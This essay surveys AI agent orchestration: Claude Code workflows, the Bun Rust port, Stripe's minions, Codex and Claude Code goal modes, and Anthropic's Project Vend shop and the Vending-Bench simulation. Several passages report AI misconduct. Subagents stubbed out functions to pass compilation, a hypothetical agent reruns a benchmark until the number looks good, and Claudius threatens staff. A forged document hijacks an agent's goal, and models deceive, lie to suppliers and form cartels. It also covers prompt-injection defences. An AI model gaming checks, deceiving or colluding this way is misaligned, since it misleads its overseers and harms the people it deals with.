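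Anthropic also separates what a person asked for from what a program wrote. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the subagents' actions. A brief that the script passes to a subagent doesn't count as a user request in that review, because Claude Code marks it as text the script computed. Without this rule, a script could supply its own authorization by including the sentence "the user wants the old accounts deleted". The keyword "ultracode" starts a workflow only in a prompt that a person types. Before version 2.1.210, it also worked in scheduled prompts and in comments on proposed code changes that Claude Code relayed into the conversation, so someone other than the user could have started a workflow by leaving a comment.

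### A plan in code can still be the model's plan

When a model writes the script, it makes the same planning decisions as a model that orchestrates turn by turn, but it makes them all before the script runs. In the route audit, the programmer set the objective, and the model chose to give each file its own subagent, wrote the briefs and left out a second check of the findings. According to Anthropic's comparison, the script determines what runs next, which is accurate while the script is running.

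Even when a system follows a fixed program, we need to know who wrote the program and whether anyone read it. Weber uses "workflow" only for sequences that no model composes, and says that systems which write their own scripts and their subagents' prompts attain "far-reaching autonomy". A dynamic workflow looks like the first kind of system while it runs, but it belongs to the second because a model wrote its script.

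A plan written as a script is complete before the first subagent starts, so the user can review all of it, whereas turn-by-turn delegation leaves only the next step to approve. Claude Code saves a copy of the script that the user can read, edit or compare with the script from an earlier run. The runtime blocks scripts from reading the clock or generating random numbers, so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls to subagents, though the subagents' answers may differ. These features help only if someone reads the script, and the approval prompt shows just a list of phases unless the user asks for more.

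A script can also outlast the request that produced it, because a user can save it as a command and share it with everyone who works on the project. A colleague who runs the command six months later may never have read the plan the model wrote. The plan is fixed by then, and a person chose to keep it, but its details may still be the ones the model wrote.

The script can also contain the rule for when to stop. In one of Anthropic's example prompts, the user asks for a workflow that fixes errors until an automatic check passes or two rounds in a row make no progress. In another, the workflow looks for unreliable tests and stops once two rounds find nothing new. In both cases the user states the rule and the script applies it. If the user leaves it out, the model has to invent one. For tasks that depend on taste, such as naming a product, the engineers suggest having a subagent review the work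 against a rubric. The loop, which another model may have written, ends when that subagent approves the work.

A script can still have an open-ended objective. For example, a script that repeatedly prompted subagents for new ways to raise the garden shop's profit would stop only when it reached the limit of 1,000 subagents.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

The largest well-documented use of dynamic workflows was a task with a clear end. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days, about 50 dynamic workflows and one supervising engineer. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025,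 and he used a model the company hadn't yet released. There is also outside evidence that the translated version works. Claude Code depends on Bun, and in July Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code, so the translated version was already running on users' machines.

Sumner made the main planning decisions before any translation began. The team would port everything at once instead of gradually, and the new code would follow the old code as closely as possible. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the model wrote up the conclusions as a guide. After a trial on three files, the workflow ran on all 1,448.

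For each file, one subagent wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. At the peak, four workflows ran side by side with 16 subagents each. Later workflows used the same pattern to fix about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. At four subagents per file, the translation alone would need 5,792 subagents, nearly six times the current limit for one run. That limit can stop a runaway loop, but it doesn't restrict the size of a job, because a person can start another run.

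Two minutes into the full translation, the subagents began to interfere with each other. They shared a working copy of the code, and one of them set aside uncommitted changes, another restored some, and a further command discarded work altogether. Sumner had the model edit the workflow to forbid these commands. Later, when the task was to make the code compile, subagents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. Written rules weren't enough for tests that could use up the machine's memory or start thousands of processes. These required "stronger isolation than 'please'", so Sumner had the operating system enforce limits. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

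For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the workflows' output and, when something went wrong, had the model change the loops rather than correcting the code by hand. This differs from approving each step or stopping the run, because Sumner left the execution decisions to the models and kept revising the plan they worked under.

The completion condition was that Bun's whole existing test suite pass on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. The suite makes about 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux alone. When everything passed, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program by hand and merged the new code. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

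The task was bounded because more subagents would have had nothing to do once the test suite passed everywhere. "The code compiles" was an equally bounded condition, but a bad one, because empty functions met it. Even the full test suite was imperfect, as the team later found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced.

The project's underlying goal, to make Bun more stable, is open-ended, and it stayed with Sumner and the team. They followed up with 11 rounds of security review and set up a program that feeds unusual inputs to Bun's parsers around the clock. The program automatically sends any bug it finds to Claude, which proposes a fix for people to review. Each fix is a bounded task, but the process that supplies these tasks runs indefinitely.

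### Routers and specialists in company assistants

Many business products give the model much less choice than a dynamic workflow does. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, built its Einstein Copilot around a library of preprogrammed actions, each limited to one task. According to Weber, a reasoning engine interprets the user's request and selects from this library. The engine can choose the wrong action, but it can't create one that Salesforce or its customer hasn't provided. Weber found nothing in Salesforce's material about whether users can confirm or undo these actions, which most of the other commercial copilots in the survey allow.

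Microsoft's recommended pattern gives the specialists more freedom. Microsoft, which hosts other firms' agents on its Foundry service, describes a generalized assistant based on several customers' systems in *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (October 2026). An orchestrator checks whether each employee's request is in scope and, if so, chooses which specialist agents will handle it. The specialists query company data through controlled tools, run code in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do little harm) and use confidential documents that may inform an answer but mustn't appear in it. The customer sets the scope, the available specialists and the data each can reach. Within those limits, a specialist may choose its own queries and write its own code.

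Some jobs in Microsoft's example continue after the assistant has replied, so the employee must be able to stop the work itself, not just close a window. Microsoft hosts the agents but leaves the customer responsible for authorization and the effects on the business, so the customer has to decide which actions need a person's approval. Some controls that would help, including points where software can intervene in an agent's tool calls, were still in preview in October, and Microsoft doesn't recommend preview features for production.

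Cisco, the network equipment company, has applied the idea of an assistant with specialists on a large scale. Estrada (2026), in *Cisco is rolling out AI agents*, reported in July that all 90,000 employees would get an agent and that the chief financial officer already had one. The agent, MyAgent, works across the company's email, meetings, documents and ticketing system. Rike and Buchanan (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal* in *The Six Challenges of Agentic AI and How to Overcome Them*, report that it has more than 800 specialized subagents behind it.

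Cisco employees define the objective and MyAgent coordinates the steps, according to company statements quoted in *Cisco Gave 90,000 Employees an AI Agent. Which Skill Expires First?* (Goryachev, 2026). MyAgent therefore has more control over the order of work than Salesforce's engine, which only matches a request to an action. Cisco controls the agent's environment instead. It approves the models, the systems they can reach and the paths data can take, as McClellan (2026) explains in *How Cisco gave 90,000 employees an AI agent*. McClellan notes that security teams usually block agents that have lasting memory and act on email and documents, and attributes MyAgent's approval to internal infrastructure that Cisco had been building since 2022.

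Cisco calls what MyAgent does "supervised autonomous workflows". Supervision could mean that the employee approves every message before it goes out and so controls each step, or only that the employee can look at a record afterward, when they can at most repair the damage. The number of subagents doesn't show how much control the employee has, because eight hundred specialists that each look something up could leave the employee with more control than one that can send email unasked.

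### Fixed steps around free agents at Stripe

Stripe, the payments company, has published a more detailed account of its design. Its coding agents, called minions, turn a written request into a pull request (a proposed code change) with "no interaction in between", according to the first part of Stripe's *Minions*. An engineer usually starts a minion by mentioning it in a Slack thread, all of which it can read. Port's *Inside the Software Factory* reports that the number of minion-written changes Stripe merged each week rose from about 1,000 to more than 1,300 in ten days in February 2026.

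The second part of Stripe's *Minions* explains the program that directs each run, which Stripe calls a blueprint. Some of its steps are agent loops, such as "Implement task", in which a model has wide latitude over how to proceed. Other steps run plain code without a model, including one that runs linters (tools that check code for common errors and style problems) and one that sends the finished change to Stripe's servers. Engineers write the blueprints, and individual teams can write special ones, for instance to move old code to a new library.

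A run goes roughly as follows. Before the model starts, code fetches the contents of links that look relevant. The model writes the change, and the blueprint runs the linters, repeating this step until the change is ready to send. Stripe's servers then run the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million and automatically apply any known fixes for those that fail. If failures remain, the minion gets one more attempt. After the second round of tests, the blueprint returns the work to the engineer, whether or not everything passes.

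A minion therefore decides how to write the change, but it can't skip the linters or give itself a third round of tests. The rule for stopping is unusually strict, because code enforces both the completion condition, passing tests, and the budget of two rounds. Stripe says it set the cap because of the cost of the tests and the diminishing returns from repeated attempts. Anthropic gives the lead agent in Research a similar reason to stop, but that agent is a model that has to judge when returns have diminished.

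People take part only at the beginning and end of a run. The engineer who started it reads the result and either sends it back with further instructions or asks another engineer to review it. InfoQ (2026) quotes a post by a Stripe engineering manager: "All code is human-reviewed". Even when Stripe's systems detect an unreliable test and create a ticket for it, a person has to press a button in the ticket to start a minion.

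Minions don't ask for permission during a run. They work on isolated machines without access to real customer data, live services or most of the internet, so a mistake affects only one machine, which Stripe can easily replace. By default, Stripe gives them a small selection of its nearly 500 internal tools and blocks destructive uses of those tools. Stripe tried to remove risky actions in advance, whereas Claude Code in manual mode asks a person about them as they come up.

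### What firms gain and what they give up

Fixed steps make the most sense for things that must happen every time. If a model ran the linters in 98 percent of cases, then at 1,300 changes a week, 26 would go forward unchecked. A step in code would miss none unless it broke. Stripe says that fixing small decisions in this way adds up to greater reliability across the system, but it hasn't shown how much. Port's list of the figures Stripe has published includes the number of merged changes and the cap on test rounds but no success rate, so we don't know how many runs engineers throw away.

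Code can also make a security rule hard to break. For sorting incoming support requests, Anthropic's engineers recommend barring the subagents that read messages from the public from taking sensitive actions, and having separate subagents act on what they find. A malicious message might mislead the subagent that reads it, but that subagent couldn't carry out the attack. If a single model both read and acted, the only protection would be its ability to recognize the attack.

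Putting the plan in code also makes records easier to check. An auditor can read the blueprint once and know which steps every run includes, but needs a log of each run to check the parts that a model decides. Stripe's engineers can see a minion's decisions and actions on a web page, and agents on Microsoft's service typically record traces of their activity by default.

Code can lower or raise token use, depending on what it replaces. When Stripe runs a linter directly, it saves the tokens a model would have used deciding to run it. But a dynamic workflow often uses more tokens than the same task in a conversation, because it makes starting many subagents easy. Anthropic's engineers advise users to consider whether a task needs the extra computing, and say that most ordinary coding doesn't need a panel of five reviewers.

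In exchange, firms lose some ability to adapt. Suppose all 40 files in the route audit rely on one faulty login module. An orchestrating model could notice the pattern after three reports, stop the audit and inspect the module. The script would run another 37 audits that found the same fault, unless the model had written a branch for this case. Stripe's minions have a related weakness. Because no one watches them, Stripe left out the means to interrupt or redirect a run, so an engineer who sees a misunderstanding on the web page has to correct it afterward.

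Fixed programs also take work to write, and one that must handle every case tends to be generic, so Anthropic's engineers prefer to have the model write a new script for each task. A firm can combine the two approaches: a model drafts the script, an engineer reads and corrects it, and the firm saves that version for everyone to use. Sumner did something close to this by trying the translation loop on three files before running it on the other 1,445. The combined approach gives the firm a plan that fits the task and that a person has checked, but someone has to check it again whenever the task changes.

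## Goals that persist after a prompt: goal modes, loops and schedules

A workflow ends when its script finishes, and an ordinary turn ends when the model stops calling tools. The agent then does nothing until someone sends another prompt, so on a long job a person has to repeatedly type "keep going". Since 2025, developers have replaced that person with software that starts the next turn automatically, which can be as simple as one line of code.

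### The Ralph loop

The developer Geoffrey Huntley (2025), in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, named the method after a character in *The Simpsons*. In its purest form it is this command:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The command sends the contents of a text file to Claude Code, waits for the run to finish, and repeats this indefinitely. Each run starts with an empty context, so only what is in files carries over: the program being written, its specifications and a to-do list. The prompt tells the model to pick the most important item on the list, implement it, test it and update the list. Huntley insists on one item per run because only about 170,000 tokens of context were available and the results got worse as it filled up.

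Huntley used the loop to build a new programming language. The model sometimes searched the code, missed a function that was already there and wrote it again. It also wrote placeholders instead of working functions. On some mornings the code no longer compiled, and Huntley had to choose between discarding the night's work and writing new prompts to rescue it. The specification also defined the same keyword in two conflicting ways, a mistake in the objective itself that Huntley noticed only after a month.

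Huntley set the overall aim, a compiler that can compile itself and a full standard library. The model chose each step and also wrote part of the objective, since it maintained the to-do list and drafted specifications for missing parts of the library. It could also add to a file of instructions on how to build and run the project, which later runs would read. If nothing was left to do, the run ended and the loop started another, so only a person could stop the process. Huntley watched the to-do list closely, and often deleted it and had the model generate a new one.

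Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a Claude Code plugin with nearly 200,000 installs, sends the same prompt again each time the session is about to end. It stops when the model outputs an agreed phrase such as "DONE" or the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds. The phrase is a weak completion condition because the model doing the work decides when to write it.

### Codex: the goal as a stored record

At the end of April 2026, OpenAI added a `/goal` command to Codex. Willison (2026) described it in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. The command left its experimental stage on May 21, when OpenAI promised that Codex would keep working toward a milestone "even across hours or days" (in a post quoted by gihyo.jp, 2026). The user types `/goal` followed by the desired outcome, which is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*.

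A Ralph loop keeps its objective in a file, while Codex keeps it in a database record attached to one thread (a single conversation with the agent). Analyses of the source code, including a long one on the Chinese developer site CSDN and 60ke's *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, describe the same fields. The record holds the objective (at most 4,000 characters), a status, an optional token budget, and a running count of tokens and seconds used. The harness updates the count after tool calls and at the end of each turn. If the user sets a budget, the record also shows how many tokens remain.

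The status can be active, paused, blocked, usage-limited, budget-limited or complete. (The April version had only four of these, according to patleeman (2026), in *Codex /goal Implementation*; "blocked" and "usage-limited" came later.) The user, the harness and the model can each change different parts of the record:

| | User | Harness | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Sets, edits, replaces or clears it | Copies it into each new turn | May create a goal when told to, if the thread has none; can't edit an existing one |
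| Status | Pauses and resumes the goal | Marks it budget-limited or usage-limited | Marks it complete or blocked |
| Budget and usage | Sets the budget | Counts tokens and time | Can read both; sets a budget only if the user asked for one |

When a turn ends, the harness runs a series of checks before it starts another:

1. The goal feature is on, and Codex is saving the thread to its database.
2. The thread isn't in Plan mode, in which the agent proposes work without carrying it out.
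3. No other turn is running.
4. No message from the user, or other input, is waiting.
5. The thread has a goal, and its status is active.
6. A second look at the database, just before the turn starts, finds the same goal still active.

The fifth check enforces the budget. When usage reaches the budget, the harness changes the status to budget-limited, and no further turn can start.

OpenAI's guide *Using Goals in Codex* adds one more rule, according to a summary in gu-log's *OpenAI's Codex Goals Guide* (2026). If the model makes no tool call in a turn that the harness started, the harness doesn't automatically start another. This prevents the model from using tokens to announce what it will do next. It is less clear how the software enforces the rule. patleeman describes a flag for it in the April version, but the analysis on CSDN found the rule mainly in a programmer's comment.

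If the checks pass, the harness starts the turn with a hidden message containing the objective, the budget figures and a page of instructions. The message presents the objective as data from the user and includes the instruction "Treat it as the task to pursue, not as higher-priority instructions". Developers train models to give some instructions, such as those of the company running the product, priority over a user's. Without this line, the model might give a goal more authority just because the harness inserted it. For example, a user may paste in a bug report that includes the sentence "ignore the rule against deleting customer data". However many times the harness repeats that sentence, it should have no more authority than it did when the user pasted it. The line is only text, so whether the model follows it depends on training.

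Most of the remaining instructions are about when to stop. The model mustn't redefine success as something smaller or easier. It must treat completion as unproven, list every requirement, find evidence for each, and count uncertain evidence as a failure. It may mark the goal as blocked only if the same obstacle has come up in at least three consecutive turns. The harness doesn't enforce these rules. According to the CSDN analysis, it accepts "complete" whenever the model submits it, and the database doesn't count obstacles. So in Codex, the model that does the work also decides when it is done, unless the user or the budget stops it first.

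These instructions address the common problem of agents declaring success too early, but they push agents toward too much checking. A model that must treat any doubt as unfinished work has a reason to check again, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips. Budgets, which would limit the checking, are optional.

The model may also write the goal. The security firm Trail of Bits uses goals to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Its engineers rarely type the `/goal` command and recommend letting Codex set the goal itself through a tool call (*How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet*, 2026). OpenAI's *Follow a goal* similarly suggests discussing a project with Codex and then asking it to set a goal and start. The user still decides whether to have a goal, but the model writes the definition of "done", and the user may not read it closely. The thread can then act as an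 orchestrator. In recent versions, it can start subagents in parallel, each with part of the objective (Vaughan, *Goal Mode*, 2026).

### Claude Code: a separate evaluator

Claude Code has a command with the same name, but a different model decides when to stop. As Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains, the user types a completion condition, and the harness starts a turn with that condition as the instruction. After each turn, it sends the condition and the conversation so far to an evaluator, by default Haiku, a small and fast model. The evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

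- **Not yet met.** The harness starts another turn, and the working model takes the reason as guidance.
- **Met.** The harness clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- **Impossible.** The evaluator has concluded that nothing could ever satisfy the condition. The harness clears the goal and records it as failed.

The evaluator is independent of the model doing the work, but it reads only the transcript and can't open files or run commands. Suppose the working model runs the tests, sees them pass, then makes one more edit that breaks the program and reports that everything works. The transcript contains a genuine passing result and no evidence of the break. The evaluator might notice that the tests ran before the last edit, but if it missed this, it would return "met". In Codex, the model that judges completion can rerun the tests, but it is judging its own work.

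Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as a test command that exits without an error, and to name anything that mustn't change. Users who want more certainty can write a Stop hook, which is a script or prompt that Claude Code runs whenever a turn ends. A script can run the tests itself, so it doesn't depend on what the model reported. The evaluator in Hermes, a Nous Research agent whose goal mode is modeled on OpenAI's, has even less information because it judges only the agent's last response.

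A goal in Claude Code can also end because of an error that only the user can fix, such as an empty credit balance, but it stays active after a temporary error, such as an overloaded server. If the model goes several turns without using a tool, the harness pauses the loop and returns control to the user. Setting a goal doesn't change the permission mode. In auto mode, a user with an active goal approves neither individual actions nor the start of each turn.

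The two products also handle limits differently. Codex counts tokens in software. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests adding words such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. The working model then reports how many turns it has used, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the limit has been reached. The limit therefore depends on both models reading and counting correctly.

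### One example: a faster checkout

OpenAI's guide illustrates a good goal with an online shop's checkout. The agent is to bring the p95 latency below 120 milliseconds on a benchmark while all the correctness tests keep passing. The p95 latency is the time within which 95 percent of requests finish. As a utility function, this goal is:

*U*(*x*) = 1 if p95 < 120 ms and all tests pass, and 0 otherwise.

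The goal "make checkout faster" sounds similar, but its natural utility function has no maximum that the agent could reach in practice:

*U*(*x*) = −p95.

Suppose the latency starts at 180 ms. The two goals then give different answers in the same situations:

| Situation at the end of a turn | "Below 120 ms with tests passing" | "Make checkout faster" |
|---|---|---|
| 135 ms, tests pass | Not complete, so another turn starts | Already faster, so a model could stop or go on |
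| 110 ms, one test fails | Not complete | A model could stop, since the goal doesn't mention tests |
| 110 ms, tests pass | Complete | A model could stop or go on |
| 130 ms, budget used up | Stopped by the budget, not complete | Stopped by the budget |
| An outside payment service alone takes 125 ms | Blocked in Codex, "impossible" in Claude Code | Neither applies, because the shop's own code could still be faster |

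Users are most likely to misread the fourth row. The agent has done useful work and stopped at 130 ms, but checkout is still too slow. In *Codex Source Dive (II)*, luna-shi uses this case to explain how Codex distinguishes running out of budget from completing the goal. The harness marks the goal as budget-limited and prompts the model to start no substantial new work, summarize its progress and leave the user with a clear next step. It also instructs the model not to mark a goal complete just because the budget is nearly gone.

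Claude Code's version is more ambiguous. If the condition reads "p95 below 120 ms, or stop after 20 turns", then it is true after 20 turns even if p95 is still 130 ms. Anthropic doesn't say which verdict the evaluator should return in that case. If it returns "met", the record will list the goal as achieved even though p95 missed the target, and the user will learn this only by reading the evaluator's reason.

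The vague goal is open-ended because a higher budget would always have helped. An agent with this goal won't necessarily run forever, though. The user has left the model to decide when to stop. It may well read "faster" casually and stop at 135 ms, or it may follow Codex's instruction not to settle for an easier version of the task and continue until the tokens run out. With the precise goal, the agent is finished at 110 ms. If the shop's developers want an even faster checkout, they can set a target of 100 ms next.

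An agent could still take shortcuts to reach a numeric target. If the benchmark's results vary by a few milliseconds, an agent at 122 ms could rerun it until it showed 119. A longer version of the goal, which gu-log reproduces, asks the agent to record the result of each run, so someone could catch this afterward. But it also lets the agent use the benchmark's fixtures, the fixed data it runs on. It would be better to forbid editing them as well, since easier data would also lower the latency.

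### Goals too vague to finish

OpenAI recommends goals that take more than one prompt but, unlike a growing backlog, have an end. Each should have one objective and one stopping condition. OpenAI's list of suitable work isn't quite consistent with this advice. It includes code migrations, but also games and prototypes that Codex "can keep improving", which have no end unless the user sets one.

Users have described agents that keep working when a goal has no clear end. Vaughan warns that "make this codebase better" leads the agent through unrelated files for hours. In *Codex /goal Command*, Ahmed (2026) describes setting a goal and returning forty minutes later to find that Codex had rewritten the same function eleven times, with no version clearly better than the one before. This is one anecdote, but we would expect this result when the goal gives no criterion for preferring one version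 to another.

Open-ended work can still have bounded goals. Nobody can show that they have found every vulnerability in a program, so Trail of Bits wrote its prompts as success criteria rather than instructions. In one case, Codex had to turn each project's publicly recorded past vulnerabilities into search rules for Semgrep, a tool that finds patterns in code. Each rule had to flag the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. A computer can check this, so Codex could finish its set of rules even though the firm can keep looking for vulnerabilities indefinitely. The rules then found 11 places in several projects that resembled the old flaws.

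Research tasks pose a different problem because the stated goal may be impossible. OpenAI's guide considers a goal to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a paper on managing financial risk with neural networks. Nobody can repeat the experiments exactly, because the original random seeds and trained models aren't available. An agent told only to "reproduce the paper" might keep trying, or it might present an approximation as a success. The guide's improved goal, as gu-log summarizes it, ends with a report that separates what the agent reproduced, what it only approximated and what it couldn't attempt. An agent can always finish such a report honestly, just as the price-list subagent could always write "not found".

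### Losing the goal when the harness compresses the context

A goal that runs for hours fills the model's context many times. Each time, the harness replaces most of the conversation with a summary, a step developers call compaction. According to the CSDN analysis, one form of compaction in Codex builds the new context from a summary and the user's most recent messages, up to about 20,000 tokens.

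The stored record is meant to protect the objective from this process. Even if the summary omits the objective, the harness reads it from the database and inserts it at the start of the next turn. But compaction can also happen in the middle of a turn, and Vaughan lists the possible loss of the hidden goal message in that case as a known limitation. Suppose the model was rerunning one test when the context filled up. The summary might contain little more than the fact that the test is nearly finished. The model could then finish the test, treat it as the whole job and mark the goal complete. The harness would not start another turn, so it would never restore the original objective.

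Users on OpenAI's forum have described similar problems. *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction* reports that Codex started large numbers of subagents and reviewers and called components complete without testing them in real conditions. A fresh task with a narrow scope worked better than continuing the old one. In *GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*, another user found the model strong on short tasks but unreliable on longer goals that depended on remembering what it had already checked. These individual complaints don't establish how often the problem occurs. Codex does display a warning that long threads and repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

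Compaction can remove rules as well as objectives. A separate post by Vaughan (2026) describes an experiment by a researcher named Chen, in which agents violated constraints at rates of 30 to 59 percent when compaction dropped them and zero percent when it preserved them. Chen's remedy is to store the constraints separately and reinsert them word for word after every compaction.

Codex does something similar for the objective, but only for text in the goal record. OpenAI tells users they can adjust a running goal by sending follow-up messages, for example to rule out an approach. Such a message is part of the conversation, so a later compaction may shorten or drop it. If the user edits the goal instead, the restriction becomes part of the record, and the harness repeats it at every new turn.

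### Timed loops, schedules and heartbeats

A timer can also keep an agent going without a completion condition. Claude Code's `/loop` command reruns a prompt at a set interval until the user stops it or the model decides the work is done. Scheduled tasks don't need an open session. Anthropic's examples are nightly tests and a morning review of new issues.

With a schedule, each run may be strictly bounded while the series has no end. If the garden shop's owner schedules the price list for every Monday, the subagents fill 60 cells and stop, then do it again a week later. The series may continue for years, but no model needs the goal of continuing it, because a timer starts each run until someone deletes the timer.

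A heartbeat check is a timer that wakes an agent at intervals to see whether anything needs attention, and the agent ends its turn if nothing does. Claude Code has a narrow form of this for goals. When background work, such as a long test run, has held up a goal for 30 minutes, the harness prompts the model to look at the running tasks and fix or stop any that are stuck. It repeats the check an hour later and then every two hours. If the user is away, the harness wakes an idle session at most three times before waiting for a new prompt. Earlier versions had no cap, so if a task never finished, the checks could have kept waking the model for as long as the session stayed open.

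An agent on a general-purpose heartbeat needs to know what to attend to each time it wakes, and a text file of standing instructions is enough. Suppose the garden shop's agent reads such a file every hour. If the instruction is "email me if a competitor undercuts one of our twelve prices", each run has a clear end, because the agent compares the prices and either sends an email or doesn't. If the instruction is "find ways to raise the shop's profit", each run may be just as short, but the objective is open-ended and the agent returns to it every hour. The timer, model and permissions could be identical in both cases.

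If only the owner can edit the file, the agent receives the same aim at every run, but if the agent can edit it too, one run can change what all the later runs pursue. Huntley let the agent edit the to-do list and the build instructions, which was useful because later runs didn't have to rediscover the right command for compiling the program. An operator can keep this benefit by giving the agent a separate file for its notes and making the file with the objective read-only.

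## Agents given an objective with no finish line

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic put a model in charge of a small shop and told it to make money. Other developers have since given models open-ended objectives in retail, machine learning research and software. Most of these projects were experiments, so their organizers published the models' instructions and mistakes in more detail than an ordinary business would.

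### An office shop run by Claude

Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the system prompt, including the line "Your task is to generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". The prompt also included a warning that Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. This sets a minimum balance but no maximum, so the objective is open-ended.

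Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer its customers, who were Anthropic employees writing to it on Slack. People from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, did physical work such as restocking the fridge for an hourly fee. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius. Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails, so Claudius couldn't write to outside suppliers. Anthropic and Andon Labs set the objective and could end the run, but Claudius made nearly all the planning decisions.

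After about a month, the shop had lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where it was free. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, although one customer estimated that they made up 99 percent of its customers. When that customer pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

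An agent that consistently maximized profit would have done none of this. Anthropic suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant customers' requests. The prompt set an open-ended goal, but the model pursued it weakly. This matters for the argument about convergent reasons, because a goal gives an agent reason to gather resources only if the agent acts on it. If an agent sets aside its profit target whenever someone asks for a discount, the target gives it little reason to gather resources.

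The oddest episode began on March 31, when Claudius made up a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. After a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find other restocking services. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recovered. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode.

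### A manager for the shopkeeper

In the second phase of the project, described in the December installment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic gave Claudius newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5), better tools and a manager. The manager, a "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash, ran on the same model as Claudius. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered merchandise.

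Selling 100 items in a week is a bounded task, so the CEO agent was doing part of an orchestrator's job by dividing an open-ended objective into bounded tasks. It didn't do this especially well. In one message, Cash gave Claudius a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, reported $2,649.20 so far, and put the remaining gap at $12,287.25 instead of the correct $12,350.80.

The shop improved, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of this to a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and doubts that the CEO, Cash, helped. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after Cash arrived, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, which implies roughly 800 or more approvals against over 100 refusals. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. On some nights the two agents exchanged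 messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning, because nothing in the setup indicated when a conversation was over. Stricter prompts eventually stopped this.

Customers also found that they could change who ran the shop and what it was for. During a vote on the CEO's name, an employee persuaded Claudius that a suggestion by a colleague, Mihir, had won. Claudius then announced that Mihir was the actual CEO, and Anthropic's overseers had to give the position back to Cash. Anthropic later let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the system. According to a passage from the newspaper quoted on Hacker News, they forged a board document that suspended Cash's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Cash discussed it with Claudius and accepted it, and everything in the machine became free.

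Omohundro's chess robot would have protected its goal, but Cash abandoned its assigned goal of pursuing profit because of a fake document. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about machines that resist correction, but it is a security hole for an operator, because anyone who can impersonate the board can rewrite the objective.

### Money as a test score

Before the office shop, Andon Labs had built a simulated one called Vending-Bench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Suppliers may be dishonest, deliveries can fail, and customers demand refunds. A run takes about 2,000 turns, according to slides from a talk by Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, published by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026).

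The model's objective is to maximize its balance, which is open-ended. The simulated year serves as a time limit, since a competent model could nearly always have earned more with another month.

Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, while Gemini 3 Pro turned the same amount into just under $5,500. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, so Opus 4.6 made around 13 percent of that. In a later test, three models ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

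These models pursued money far more consistently than Claudius did. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models were deceptive and sought power over others to win. Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and Andon Labs found no examples of it being deceptive or seeking power. It also earned less, but one model isn't enough to show that honesty was the cause.

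The behavior returned in a later model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices. The model wrote that it could make money by "locking him into a dependent relationship" in which it ran the supply chain. It also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. In a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, and in Andon Labs' other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

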